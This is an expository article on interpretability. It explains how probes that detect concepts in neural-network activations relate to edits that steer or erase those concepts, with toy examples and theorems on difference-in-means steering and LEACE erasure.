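# Detecting and editing concepts in neural networks when the probe and the edit belong to different function classes

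## What are probes and edits, and how can they fail to match?

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them repeatedly until it produces an output. Interpretability researchers look for human concepts in the intermediate numbers, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is positive, or whose disc is on a square of a game board. They usually use a probe, a classifier trained on these numbers to predict whether a concept is present. Many also make edits, changing the numbers or the network's weights to try to strengthen, weaken or remove the concept.

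A common recipe is to train a probe, then edit at the layer where the probe works best or along the direction it supplies. But the probe and the edit often belong to different function classes. A researcher may detect a concept with a small neural network and edit it by adding one fixed vector everywhere, or detect it with a flat boundary and edit it with a flexible learned function. Some mathematical guarantees link the probe and the edit when their classes match. When the classes differ, success with one is much weaker evidence of success with the other than the recipe assumes.

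### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector for each token position. In Llama-3-8B, each vector contains 4,096 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

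Each attention and feed-forward block adds its output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes the stream at a given token after layer ℓ as the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks through layer ℓ. That vector, at one layer and one token position, is called an activation and written h. After the last layer, a final matrix turns h into a score for every possible next token. Editing by addition is appealing partly because the network's own blocks also work by addition.

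### Probes, and two small data sets

A linear probe computes a score, s(h) = w·h + b, from an activation h, using a weight vector w and a constant b. It classifies the concept as present when the score is high, and its decision boundary is flat. Logistic regression can learn w from labelled examples. Another choice for w is the difference in means, δ, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and needs no training. A third is the discriminant direction, which multiplies δ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix Σ to discount directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot.

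δ and the discriminant direction can point to quite different places, and a toy example makes this easy to follow. Take two Gaussian clouds in the plane, one for each class, centred at (0.5, 0) with the concept and (−0.5, 0) without it, so that δ = (1, 0). Within each class both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

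We call these the tilted clouds. The concept shifts only the first coordinate. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept by itself, but it is highly correlated with the noise in the first, so a probe can use it to cancel that noise.

Nonlinear probes allow curved boundaries. The usual choice is a small neural network with one hidden layer. A quadratic probe adds products of pairs of coordinates to the linear score. A kernel probe scores h by its similarity to labelled examples, so the boundary's shape does not have to be fixed in advance.

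The second toy data set shows why a nonlinear probe can be useful. It has four equally common points, which we call the four clusters. The concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have their mean at the origin, so δ is zero, and no linear probe improves on guessing in the sense defined below. But the product of the two coordinates is +1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent, so a quadratic probe detects the concept perfectly.

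Researchers disagree about which probe to prefer, and Davies and Khakzar (2024) set out the arguments in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. A classifier network has to make its classes linearly separable by its final layer, which favours linear probes there. Earlier layers don't have to meet this requirement, and since the network is highly nonlinear, it may well encode some properties nonlinearly. But an expressive probe with enough training data can learn a task by itself, whatever the activations contain.

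*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained small neural networks as probes to predict answers from activations. On a task about the colours of objects, the right answer was among the probe's top ten predictions 82 to 88% of the time across six models. A control probe trained on the same activations with shuffled labels reached 88 to 99%, so the real probe had learned little more than which answers are common.

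### Present to whom?

A function class is a set of functions from which a probe or an edit may come, such as all linear functions or all neural networks of a certain size. The statement "the concept is present in this layer" is incomplete unless it specifies a class of probes. In the four clusters, for example, quadratic probes can detect the concept but linear probes cannot.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a quantity, V-information. Let 𝒱 be the class of permitted probes, each of which outputs a probability for every value of the concept Z and each of which may also ignore its input. Then

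$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Z) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\,[-\log q(Z)] \;-\; \inf_{q \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\,[-\log q(Z \mid h)]$$

The first term is the average loss of the best constant guess, and the second is the average loss of the best probe in 𝒱 that takes h as input. The difference is how much using h reduces the loss for that class. Enlarging 𝒱 can never lower V-information. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

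Linear probes extract 0 bits of information from the four clusters, while quadratic probes extract 1 bit, the maximum. For the tilted clouds, linear probes extract all the available information, because the discriminant direction is optimal for two Gaussian classes of the same shape.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when data is processed. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text, but a reader without the means to decrypt it cannot use that information. The layers of a network can similarly make information usable, which matters for edits. Davies and Khakzar describe an experiment in which researchers removed all linearly predictive information about a property at one layer, but linear probes could often recover the property at a later layer.

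Guardedness uses V-information to set a target for erasure. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) call a concept guarded against a class 𝒱 when the V-information left after an edit is below a small threshold ε. If none is left, no probe in 𝒱 predicts the concept better than a constant guess. Linear guardedness is the case where 𝒱 is the set of linear probes. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an erasure method of the same name, extends the definition from the logarithmic loss above to any convex loss. It also proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when all classes have the same mean representation.

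"No better than a constant guess" refers to the loss, and a linear probe can still beat a constant guess on other measures, such as accuracy. In the four clusters, which are linearly guarded, the rule "concept present if the coordinates sum to more than 1" classifies three of the four points correctly. AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example with the concept above a random one without it, is exactly 0.5 for every linear score on these points because each class is symmetric about the origin. Equal class means do not guarantee this in general, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*.

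### Edits

The simplest edit is additive steering, which replaces h with h + αv, where the vector v and the strength α are the same for every input. A projection removes the component of h along a unit vector u by replacing h with h − (u·h)u. Both are special cases of an affine edit, Ah + b, with a fixed matrix A and vector b. Researchers in this area conventionally call all of these edits linear, although an edit with nonzero b is not strictly linear.

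How a researcher finds v does not determine the edit's function class. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compares using a probe's weight vector, using the difference in means, and optimising v directly by backpropagating through the frozen model. All three methods give additive edits that differ only in the vector they add.

Other edits depend on the input in ways that no fixed matrix can express. One common method computes the gradient of a nonlinear probe for each input and moves the activation in that direction, which is where the probe's score rises fastest. *Curveball Steering* (2026) instead uses a kernel method, because the best steering directions for separate clusters of activations differed substantially from the global difference in means used in ordinary steering.

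It would be easy to assume that an input-dependent edit must be nonlinear. It need not be. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, start from a quadratic probe, f(h) = hᵀWh + w·h + b with W symmetric. Its gradient is 2Wh + w, so a step along the gradient gives

$$h + \alpha(2Wh + w) = (I + 2\alpha W)\,h + \alpha w$$

The size and direction of the change vary with h, yet the edit is affine. They also prove a converse, that among smooth probes, only polynomials of degree two or less have affine gradient steps. A plain gradient step on any smooth probe more complicated than a quadratic is therefore an edit outside the affine class.

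Edits can also change weights. The best-known case is knowledge editing, which makes a model give a new answer to a factual question. Some edits to activations can also be made by changing weights. If a linear layer with weight matrix M produced h, then the affine edit that replaces h with Ah + b has the same effect as replacing M with AM and adjusting the layer's constant term. Zhu and Khalili use this to build their edit permanently into a model, so that it adds no computation when the model runs.

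### The four pairings

A probe and an edit can each be linear or nonlinear, so there are four ways to pair them. One small network provides examples of two of these pairings.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on move sequences from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Linear probes for the state of each square (black, white or empty) were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, while a nonlinear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, had an error rate as low as 1.7%. The edit was also nonlinear. Li and colleagues used gradient descent to change the activation until this probe classified one chosen square as holding a different disc, then repeated the procedure at each subsequent layer. The network's predicted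 moves changed to fit the altered board.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% for black and white. Their edit was also linear, adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at every layer. Over 1,000 test cases, it left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted set of legal moves, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit.

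The four clusters also appear in this example. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and let t be +1 on odd turns and −1 on even ones. A disc is black exactly when the product mt is +1. Ownership is linear in the network's activations, so colour, which depends on the product, is not. The 75% accuracy of linear probes on colour is also weak evidence that the network encodes colour linearly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gave a linear probe only a record of where each disc was first placed, ignoring all flips, and it reached 76.8% on colour, slightly more than the 74.5% of a probe on the activations. With ownership labels, the probe on the activations did much better, 98.6% to 80.8%. Whether a concept is "linearly encoded" can thus depend on how the label is worded.

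*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) pairs a nonlinear probe with a linear edit. The probe passes the activation through a small neural network, with about 2.4 million parameters for the model Gemma-2-2B, and then through the model's own output matrix. The edit adds the difference between the mean activation where the target answer is correct and the mean where it is not, a vector that doesn't depend on anything the probe's network learns.

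Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested the remaining combination, a linear probe with a nonlinear edit, in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They edited the language model BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". Some edits were linear. Others followed the gradient of a neural-network probe, with a cap on how far any coordinate could move. They evaluated every edit with separate linear and neural-network probes, so the study covers all four pairings. Both types of evaluation probe gave the same ranking of methods at each layer. The gradient edits did best in layers 1 to 9 and a linear edit did best in layers 10 to 12, which fits the argument that networks' representations become more linear in the later layers.

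A probe and an edit can belong to the same function class and still not match. In the tilted clouds, the best linear probe and the difference in means are both single vectors, but they point in different directions. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar mismatch in real language models.

### What exactly changed?

In a paper, "the edit worked" may mean that a probe's score changed, that the concept in the activation changed, or that the model's behaviour changed. These claims need different evidence.

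Adding αv to an activation h changes the score of a linear probe with weights w by α(w·v). This change is the same for every input, so unless w and v are perpendicular, some strength α will produce any chosen score. *RAPTOR* (2026) trains logistic probes and steers along them. One of its success rates requires the probe's probability to reach 0.9999 when steering towards a concept, or fall to 0.0001 when steering away. At the edited layer, meeting these thresholds follows from arithmetic and would be possible even if the direction had no effect on the rest of the network.

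To support a claim about the concept itself, researchers have to check the edit with a different probe from the one used to make it. Canby and colleagues trained their evaluation probes on separate data and measured completeness, meaning how fully the edit changed the target property, and selectivity, meaning how little it disturbed another property (here, whether a nearby noun such as "keys" is singular or plural). In BERT's final layer, one gradient edit scored 0.89 for completeness but only 0.40 for selectivity, so it changed the target property but also disturbed the other one considerably. Even this check covers only the classes of probe that the researchers tried.

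*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports five cases in which an edit worked although probes failed. Adding a vector made a model produce the right answer, with success rates between 0.46 and 0.90, but none of the paper's decoders, including a small neural network, could recover that answer from the unsteered activations.

How well an edit appears to work can also depend on how behaviour is measured. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards treating conversations as high-stakes. They first asked the model whether a low-stakes transcript was high-stakes, and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that steering closed the whole gap between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts. At the largest strength, steering with the difference in means scored 1.34. They then let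 the steered model write its own replies and had another language model rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly these showed the target behaviour. The average rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, the two measures moved in opposite directions at one strength. The model's yes-or-no answers shifted away from sycophancy, while the average rating of its replies rose from about 1 to 9.42. Each average comes from 24 replies rated by a single judge that was not checked against human raters, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. However, noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

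## What is guaranteed when probe and edit are both linear?

Most provable results about probes and edits apply when the probe is linear and the edit is affine. These results depend only on means and covariances, so you can check them by hand on the tilted clouds.

### Adding the difference in means

One of these results began as an explanation for an experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Sam Marks and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, then steered language models along each probe's direction. The probes were similarly accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations. But in 7 of 8 conditions, steering with the difference in means, δ, had a larger effect than steering with logistic regression or an unsupervised method, and often a much larger one.

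*MURANO* (2026), which introduces a software toolkit for such experiments, replicated the basic effect. It measured how much of the model's original gap between TRUE and FALSE the edit closed. Adding δ to false statements closed 0.88 of the gap, and subtracting it from true statements closed 0.98. Marks and Tegmark had found 0.85 and 0.97.

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, the research group that led the work on LEACE, offered a mathematical explanation. Researchers label statements as true or false, but the network may represent something slightly different, such as whether people commonly believe the statement. Nobody knows the weights w of the linear score that best captures the network's version of the concept. Belrose assumes only that this score is admissible, meaning that it predicts the researchers' labels with lower loss than the best constant guess. The loss must be convex, and raising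 the score must never increase the loss when the concept is present or decrease it when the concept is absent. The usual logarithmic loss meets these conditions.

Belrose's first theorem is that every admissible probe has w·δ > 0. To prove it, suppose that w·δ is zero or negative.

1. The probe's average score with the concept is then no higher than its average score without it.
2. Replace every example's score with the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot increase the average loss.
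3. Now replace both class averages with the overall average. Examples with the concept get a score at least as high as before, and examples without it get one at least as low, so again the loss cannot increase.
4. Every example now has the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. The original probe did no better than this guess, so it was not admissible.

The second theorem is the converse. If w·δ > 0, then some positive multiple of w, with a suitable constant, gives an admissible probe. For the logarithmic loss there is a short way to see this. Start from the best constant guess and mix in a small multiple c of the score w·h. If p is the share of examples with the concept, the loss initially changes at the rate

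$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\mathbb E[\text{loss}]\,\Big|_{c=0} = -\,p(1-p)\,(w\cdot\delta)$$

This is negative, so a little of the score improves on the constant guess.

By the third theorem, δ is the only steering direction that pushes every admissible probe the right way. Adding a vector u to an activation changes a probe's score by w·u, so the edit pushes the probe the right way when w·u > 0. By the first theorem, this holds for every admissible probe when u = δ. To rule out other directions, the weights can be written as w = kδ + v, where v is perpendicular to δ. By the second theorem, k must be positive, but v can be any perpendicular vector. If u has a component perpendicular to δ, a long enough v pointing against that component makes w·u negative.

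The tilted clouds show how this can go wrong for a very good probe. The discriminant direction there is proportional to (1, −0.9), and a probe along it has an AUROC of 0.95. Suppose the network instead uses the weights (1, 2), which give a poor but admissible probe with an AUROC of about 0.60. A step of (1, −0.9) changes this probe's score by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, while a step of δ = (1, 0) raises it by 1. Steering along the best available probe can therefore lower the scores of other admissible probes, while steering along δ never lowers an admissible probe's score.

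This guarantee covers only the sign of the change, not its size. Adding δ once raises a probe's score by w·δ, which is exactly the gap between the probe's average scores for the two classes. That gap is large compared with the ordinary variation in scores if the probe is strong, but it can be negligible if the probe is barely admissible. For example, the weights (0.01, 1) on the tilted clouds are admissible, but adding δ raises the score by only 0.01, while scores within a class have a standard deviation of about 1. Belrose correctly describes δ as the direction with the best worst case, since every other direction lowers the score of some admissible probe. But even with δ, the increase can be arbitrarily close to zero.

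So the theorems give a reason to prefer δ when the network's weights are unknown, but they don't guarantee that it will work well. In the 70-billion-parameter model that Marks and Tegmark tested, the δ from statements about cities and their negations steered poorly, while the δ from comparisons of numbers steered well. Both outcomes are compatible with the theorems. Only experiments can show how δ compares with the discriminant direction in practice, and Sadeghi and Becker tested a family of directions between the two.

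### Erasing a concept by making the means equal

Adding the same vector to every activation shifts both class means equally, so the difference between them doesn't change and a newly trained probe will detect the concept as well as before. To stop linear probes from detecting the concept, an edit has to make the two means equal.

For two classes, Belrose's first two theorems show why linear guardedness requires equal means. If δ is zero, then w·δ is zero for every w, so no linear probe is admissible. Otherwise, setting w = δ makes w·δ positive, so some linear probe is admissible. *LEACE* adds an equivalent condition, that every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label. If Z is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, the covariance of h with Z is p(1 − p)δ, which is zero exactly when δ is zero.

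An affine edit Ah + b turns the difference in means into Aδ. It erases the concept from linear probes exactly when Aδ = 0, whatever b is. A great many edits meet this condition, including the useless one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the affine edit that meets it with the smallest average squared change to the activations. In general it works in three steps:

- It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and no two coordinates correlate.
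- It finds the part of each rescaled activation that lies in the directions that covary with the label.
- It converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the activation.

With two classes, these steps reduce to one line. Let μ be the overall mean activation and Σ the within-class covariance. Then

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

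The paper uses the covariance of all activations rather than Σ, but for two classes the result is the same. The fraction is a linear score computed with the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ, and the edit subtracts δ multiplied by this score. LEACE therefore uses the best linear probe to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then removes it along a different direction, the line that joins the class means.

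On the tilted clouds, with the two classes equally common, μ is zero and the fraction works out as x₁ − 0.9x₂. Subtracting this multiple of (1, 0) gives

$$(x_1, x_2) \;\to\; (0.9\,x_2,\; x_2)$$

LEACE leaves the second coordinate unchanged and replaces the first with 0.9x₂, the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts. Projecting out δ instead gives (0, x₂), which also erases the concept but removes the correlation between the coordinates. The average squared change is 1.25 for the projection and 0.44 for LEACE.

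*LEACE* proves that the same eraser makes the smallest change under every measure of size that comes from an inner product.

In practice, LEACE can also change a representation much less than an older method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and projects out the directions it finds. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The older method had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common one.

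They also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier had correctly identified men and women in the same profession at different rates, and erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. But the gap rose again to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased representations. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees equal average scores for men and women overall. The gap depends on yes-or-no decisions within each profession, where men and women can still differ on average.

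### Erasing when the labels are known

LEACE has to estimate from the activation itself whether the concept is present. Sometimes the label is available for every input, as it often is in interpretability experiments, and then a smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI calls it Oracle LEACE. It predicts the activation from the label by ordinary least squares, subtracts the prediction and restores the overall mean. For two classes the result is

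$$h' = h + (p - Z)\,\delta$$

If the classes are equally common, the edit moves every activation without the concept by +δ/2 and every activation with it by −δ/2. Both class means move to their midpoint, and the edit needs no covariance matrix. No edit of any kind can make the means equal with a smaller average squared change. On the tilted clouds, the average squared change is 0.25, compared with 0.44 for LEACE. The extra 0.19 is the variance of the noise in LEACE's estimate of the label.

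*Representation Surgery* (2024) gives a closely related result for affine edits that change the activations of only one of the two classes. Among such edits that achieve linear guardedness, the smallest in the least-squares sense is a shift by the difference in means, δ. Practitioners had already adopted this form of steering because it worked.

A serious drawback of Oracle LEACE is that its edit depends on the label and can leave traces of it. Suppose an activation is a single number. Without the concept it is 0 or 1 equally often, and with the concept it is 1 three-quarters of the time. The best guess from this number is right 62.5% of the time. The difference in means is 0.25, so Oracle LEACE adds 0.125 to the examples without the concept and subtracts 0.125 from those with it. The means are now equal, but the possible values are 0.125 and 1.125 without the concept, and −0.125 and 0.875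 with it, so anyone can tell the label from the number with certainty.

EleutherAI reports the same problem in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It suggests using the method on frozen models, which can't adapt to the traces. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the label, because it computes the edited activation from the original activation alone.

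### Replacing one concept with another

Many people who steer models remove a concept by projecting out δ, without using a covariance matrix. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is optimal, and the same edit as LEACE, if the activations have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. The tilted clouds do not meet this condition, so the projection changed them nearly three times as much as necessary.

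They then extended the theory from erasing a concept to switching it. Subtracting twice what LEACE subtracts reverses the covariance between activation and label instead of removing it. On the tilted clouds, this edit sends (x₁, x₂) to (1.8x₂ − x₁, x₂), and the two class centres swap.

A full swap is often not what people want. An edit that turns horses into motorcycles in this way will also turn motorcycles into horses. MidSteer, the method the paper is named after, asks for a one-way change. It requires the edited activation to covary with the source concept's label as the original activation covaried with the target's. Let c₁ and c₂ be the covariances of the activation with the source and target labels, and S the covariance of all activations. For one source and one target, the smallest affine edit that does this is

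$$h' = h + \frac{c_1^{\top}S^{-1}(h-\mu)}{c_1^{\top}S^{-1}c_1}\,(c_2 - c_1)$$

As in LEACE, a covariance-adjusted score measures how much of the source concept is present. The edit then moves the activation by that amount from source to target. If c₂ is zero, the formula becomes LEACE.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested switching the concept "horse" to "motorcycle" in SDXL, an image generator, and scored how well each image matched a concept. When the prompt asked for a horse, all three methods raised the motorcycle score from 49.1 to about 69. When it asked for a motorcycle, the two symmetric methods lowered the motorcycle score from 70.7 to about 53, while MidSteer left it unchanged.

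The results on language are more mixed. On Llama-2-7B-chat, switching toxicity to helpfulness reduced a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 at the largest strength, while plain steering at that strength increased it slightly and badly damaged unrelated content. However, the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. The best toxicity result used a strength of 5, but the proof covers a strength of 1. At 5, the edit overshoots the covariance it was designed to match, so the theorem explains the edit's form better than its success.

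### Moving a probe to a chosen score

None of the steering theorems settles how far to move. With a linear probe, though, a researcher can calculate the distance. To move the score from s(h) to a target g, the added vector θ must satisfy w·θ = g − s(h). Since w·θ can never exceed the length of w times the length of θ, the shortest possible θ points along w:

$$\theta = \frac{g - s(h)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\;w$$

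For a logistic probe, a target probability q corresponds to the score g = ln(q/(1 − q)).

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) builds a steering method on this step. The user chooses an allowed range for the probe's output, for example a probability of toxicity below 0.005. If an activation is already in the range, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it takes the shortest step to the edge of the range. The same formula appears in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026).

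The step is affine when it is applied to every input with a single target g, because it projects all activations onto the hyperplane where the score equals g. It is no longer affine if it skips inputs whose score is already acceptable. The step uses w to compute the size of the edit, as LEACE does if w is the discriminant direction, but it also moves the activation along w. That is enough to fix this probe's score but not to erase the concept. On the tilted clouds, moving every activation to the same score on the best probe still leaves the class means different, and a new linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.63.

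"Shortest" here means shortest in Euclidean distance, and unlike in LEACE, the choice of distance matters. If the squared length of a step is θᵀMθ for some positive-definite matrix M, the shortest step points along M⁻¹w. One common choice is M = Σ⁻¹, which counts a step as longer in directions where activations vary little. The shortest step then points along Σw, which for the discriminant probe, where w = Σ⁻¹δ, is δ. Whether to steer along the probe's weights or along the difference in means can thus depend on how one measures the size of a change. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) instead minimises a penalty weighted by the covariance of the activations while keeping each activation's length fixed.

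*RAPTOR* uses the Euclidean step to reach its high probability targets. On the tilted clouds, a target of 0.9999 requires a score of 9.21 on the best probe. Examples that have the concept average 2.63, and only about one in 500 of them reaches 9.21. Real activations are usually easier to separate than this, and in RAPTOR's tests between 17% and 46% of them met the target before any edit.

The method reached its target in every case, but the step length varied widely. The median ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 across eight settings, while the longest step was 249, and the longest steps were mostly in late layers. Some of this variation may have little to do with the concept. The step length is the missing score divided by the length of w, so a stronger regularisation penalty makes w shorter and the step longer. RAPTOR sets the penalty separately for each layer to maximise accuracy, which depends on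 which side of the boundary an example falls and not on the length of w. Two layers could therefore need very different steps to reach 0.9999 even if the concept were equally easy to move in both.

The researchers warn that reaching the target does not guarantee good output, and their examples show this. When they steered a neutral prompt towards hate speech, the model wrote, "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." They also had a language model rate steered film reviews from 1 to 10, without telling it which method had produced them. On the 160 cases where every method gave a valid output, the strength of the target sentiment rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with RAPTOR. A competing method reached only 2.14, but RAPTOR's increase is still small for an edit that had made the probe almost certain.

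Cheng and Amo Alonso show that controlling the probe would mean controlling the output if, at every possible activation, the probe gave the same score as running the rest of the network and then scoring the text. They acknowledge that this rarely holds. In their experiments with Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, tightening the range steadily reduced toxic or negative text, but even extreme values did not eliminate either. Steering from English to Spanish covered the full range from 0 to 1. Toxicity covered the narrowest range, even though its probes were about 90% accurate, compared with just over 80% for sentiment.

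### What the proofs assume

The theorems apply to true means and covariances, but researchers have only estimates. If activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with variance 1 within a class, and a researcher averages 1,000 examples per class, the error in the estimate of δ will typically have length 2.9. Most of that error is perpendicular to δ, and the guarantee for all admissible probes applies only along δ. LEACE and MidSteer also need a covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for activations of this size. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated theirs from 50,000 samples, and Belrose and colleagues used about 4.2 million tokens for their largest experiments. An eraser makes the means exactly equal on the data used to fit it, but only approximately equal on new data.

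If the new data come from a different source, even a perfect estimate may not help. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained their language probes on sentences from news, travel guides and books. With Gemma-2-2B, the average probability that the steered text was Spanish was 0.91 on similar sentences, 0.61 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.29 on computer code. With Llama-3-8B, it was still 0.89 on code.

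Each proof also concerns a single layer. LiSeCo edits many layers but calculates each edit separately, because later layers respond in ways too complicated for a closed-form solution. The total change may therefore be larger than necessary. Editing one layer also shifts the activations in all later ones, so statistics collected from the unedited network no longer describe them. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit their erasers one layer after another.

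Finally, the guarantees cover only linear readers, and the rest of a neural network is nonlinear. In the tilted clouds, both classes have the same Gaussian shape, so once LEACE makes their means equal, the distributions are identical and no probe of any kind can tell them apart. In the four clusters, however, the class means already coincide, so Belrose's theorems give no steering direction and LEACE leaves every point where it was. A quadratic probe therefore works as well as before.

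## Is the best linear probe also the best steering direction?

On the tilted clouds, steering along the best probe means adding the discriminant direction, (1, −0.9), to every activation. This direction is a far better probe than the difference in means, δ, which has an AUROC of 0.76.

For a network with the weights (1, 2), this step lowered the score while δ raised it. Suppose more generally that the score is x₁ + cx₂, and that a higher score makes the model behave more as if the concept were present. Adding δ raises the score for any c, but adding (1, −0.9) raises it only if c is below 1.11, so with the weights (1, 1.2) the best probe already steers the wrong way. The vector (1, −0.9) is also 1.35 times as long as δ. When the two are scaled to the same length, it raises the score more than δ does only if c is below −0.38.

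On these clouds, δ has another advantage that doesn't depend on the score being linear. Adding δ to the activations without the concept moves their cloud exactly onto the cloud with the concept, so anything later layers compute from the activation has the same distribution as if the concept had been present. Adding (1, −0.9) instead moves the cloud to about two standard deviations to one side of the target. Real classes rarely have identical shapes, so even δ usually gives only an approximate match.

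Marks and Tegmark's experiments with truth directions were one of two early signs of the problem in language models. The other was *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which aimed to make a model's answers more truthful. According to Sadeghi and Becker's summary, δ could steer better than a trained probe there too. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls this the predict/control discrepancy and suggests one possible cause. An attention layer might copy information from the previous token into the current one, multiplying it by a matrix A. If v is the direction for toxicity, the activation can then contain v when the current word is toxic, or Av when the previous word is. A probe trained on the last word of each prompt, usually a harmless function word, would learn Av. But the toxicity of the next word might depend mostly on v, and then steering along the probe would have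 little effect. The paper presents this as a plausible explanation and doesn't test it.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same difficulty with linear classifiers trained on brain recordings. Many took a large weight on an electrode to mean that the electrode recorded the brain activity of interest. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed why this can be wrong. Suppose one electrode records the signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second recording from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second electrode's weight is as large as the first's although it records none of the signal, so a surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

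They distinguish a filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each measurement. A filter has to pick up the signal and also cancel noise, and its weights mix the two tasks. For a single signal, a simple formula turns a filter w into its pattern a:

$$a \propto \Sigma_h\, w$$

Here Σₕ is the covariance matrix of all the data, with both classes pooled. On the tilted clouds, with the classes equally common, the discriminant direction gives

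$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is proportional to δ. Sadeghi and Becker show that this always happens with two classes. The pattern that belongs to the discriminant direction is the difference in means.

A probe is a filter, a function that turns an activation into a score, while a steering vector is a displacement added to the activation. The pattern is the more natural choice for steering because it resembles the change that the concept itself makes, but it is not guaranteed to work. It describes where the concept shows up in the data, but not which parts later layers use. It also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. If the true statements in a data set are longer than the false ones, δ will partly be a direction for length.

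### Why the choice of coordinates matters

A probe and a steering vector have the same format, a list of numbers as long as the activation, so it is easy to use one as the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that the two lists transform differently under a change of coordinates.

For example, suppose we record the second coordinate of the tilted clouds in units one-tenth the size, so its values become ten times larger. The difference in means, δ, is still (1, 0). The discriminant probe now needs the weights (1, −0.09) to produce the same scores as before, but a displacement by the old weights, (1, −0.9), becomes (1, −9) in the new units. Adding the probe's weights to the activation therefore makes a physically different edit depending on the units, while adding δ makes the same edit in both.

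If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates from h to Ah, a displacement v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no fixed rule for turning probes into displacements gives the same edit under every invertible change of coordinates, except the rule that turns every probe into zero. A rule needs something besides the probe, such as an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Using a probe's weights directly as a steering vector amounts to choosing the ordinary dot product. Haufe and colleagues' formula instead uses the covariance of the data, and it gives the same edit in any units because the covariance changes with the units.

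In some parts of a transformer, the coordinates are arbitrary. An attention head takes dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged. In standard attention, two models could therefore behave identically on every input even though probes on their queries point in different directions. This change of coordinates doesn't affect the residual stream, where most steering takes place.

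### An inner product from the model's own vocabulary

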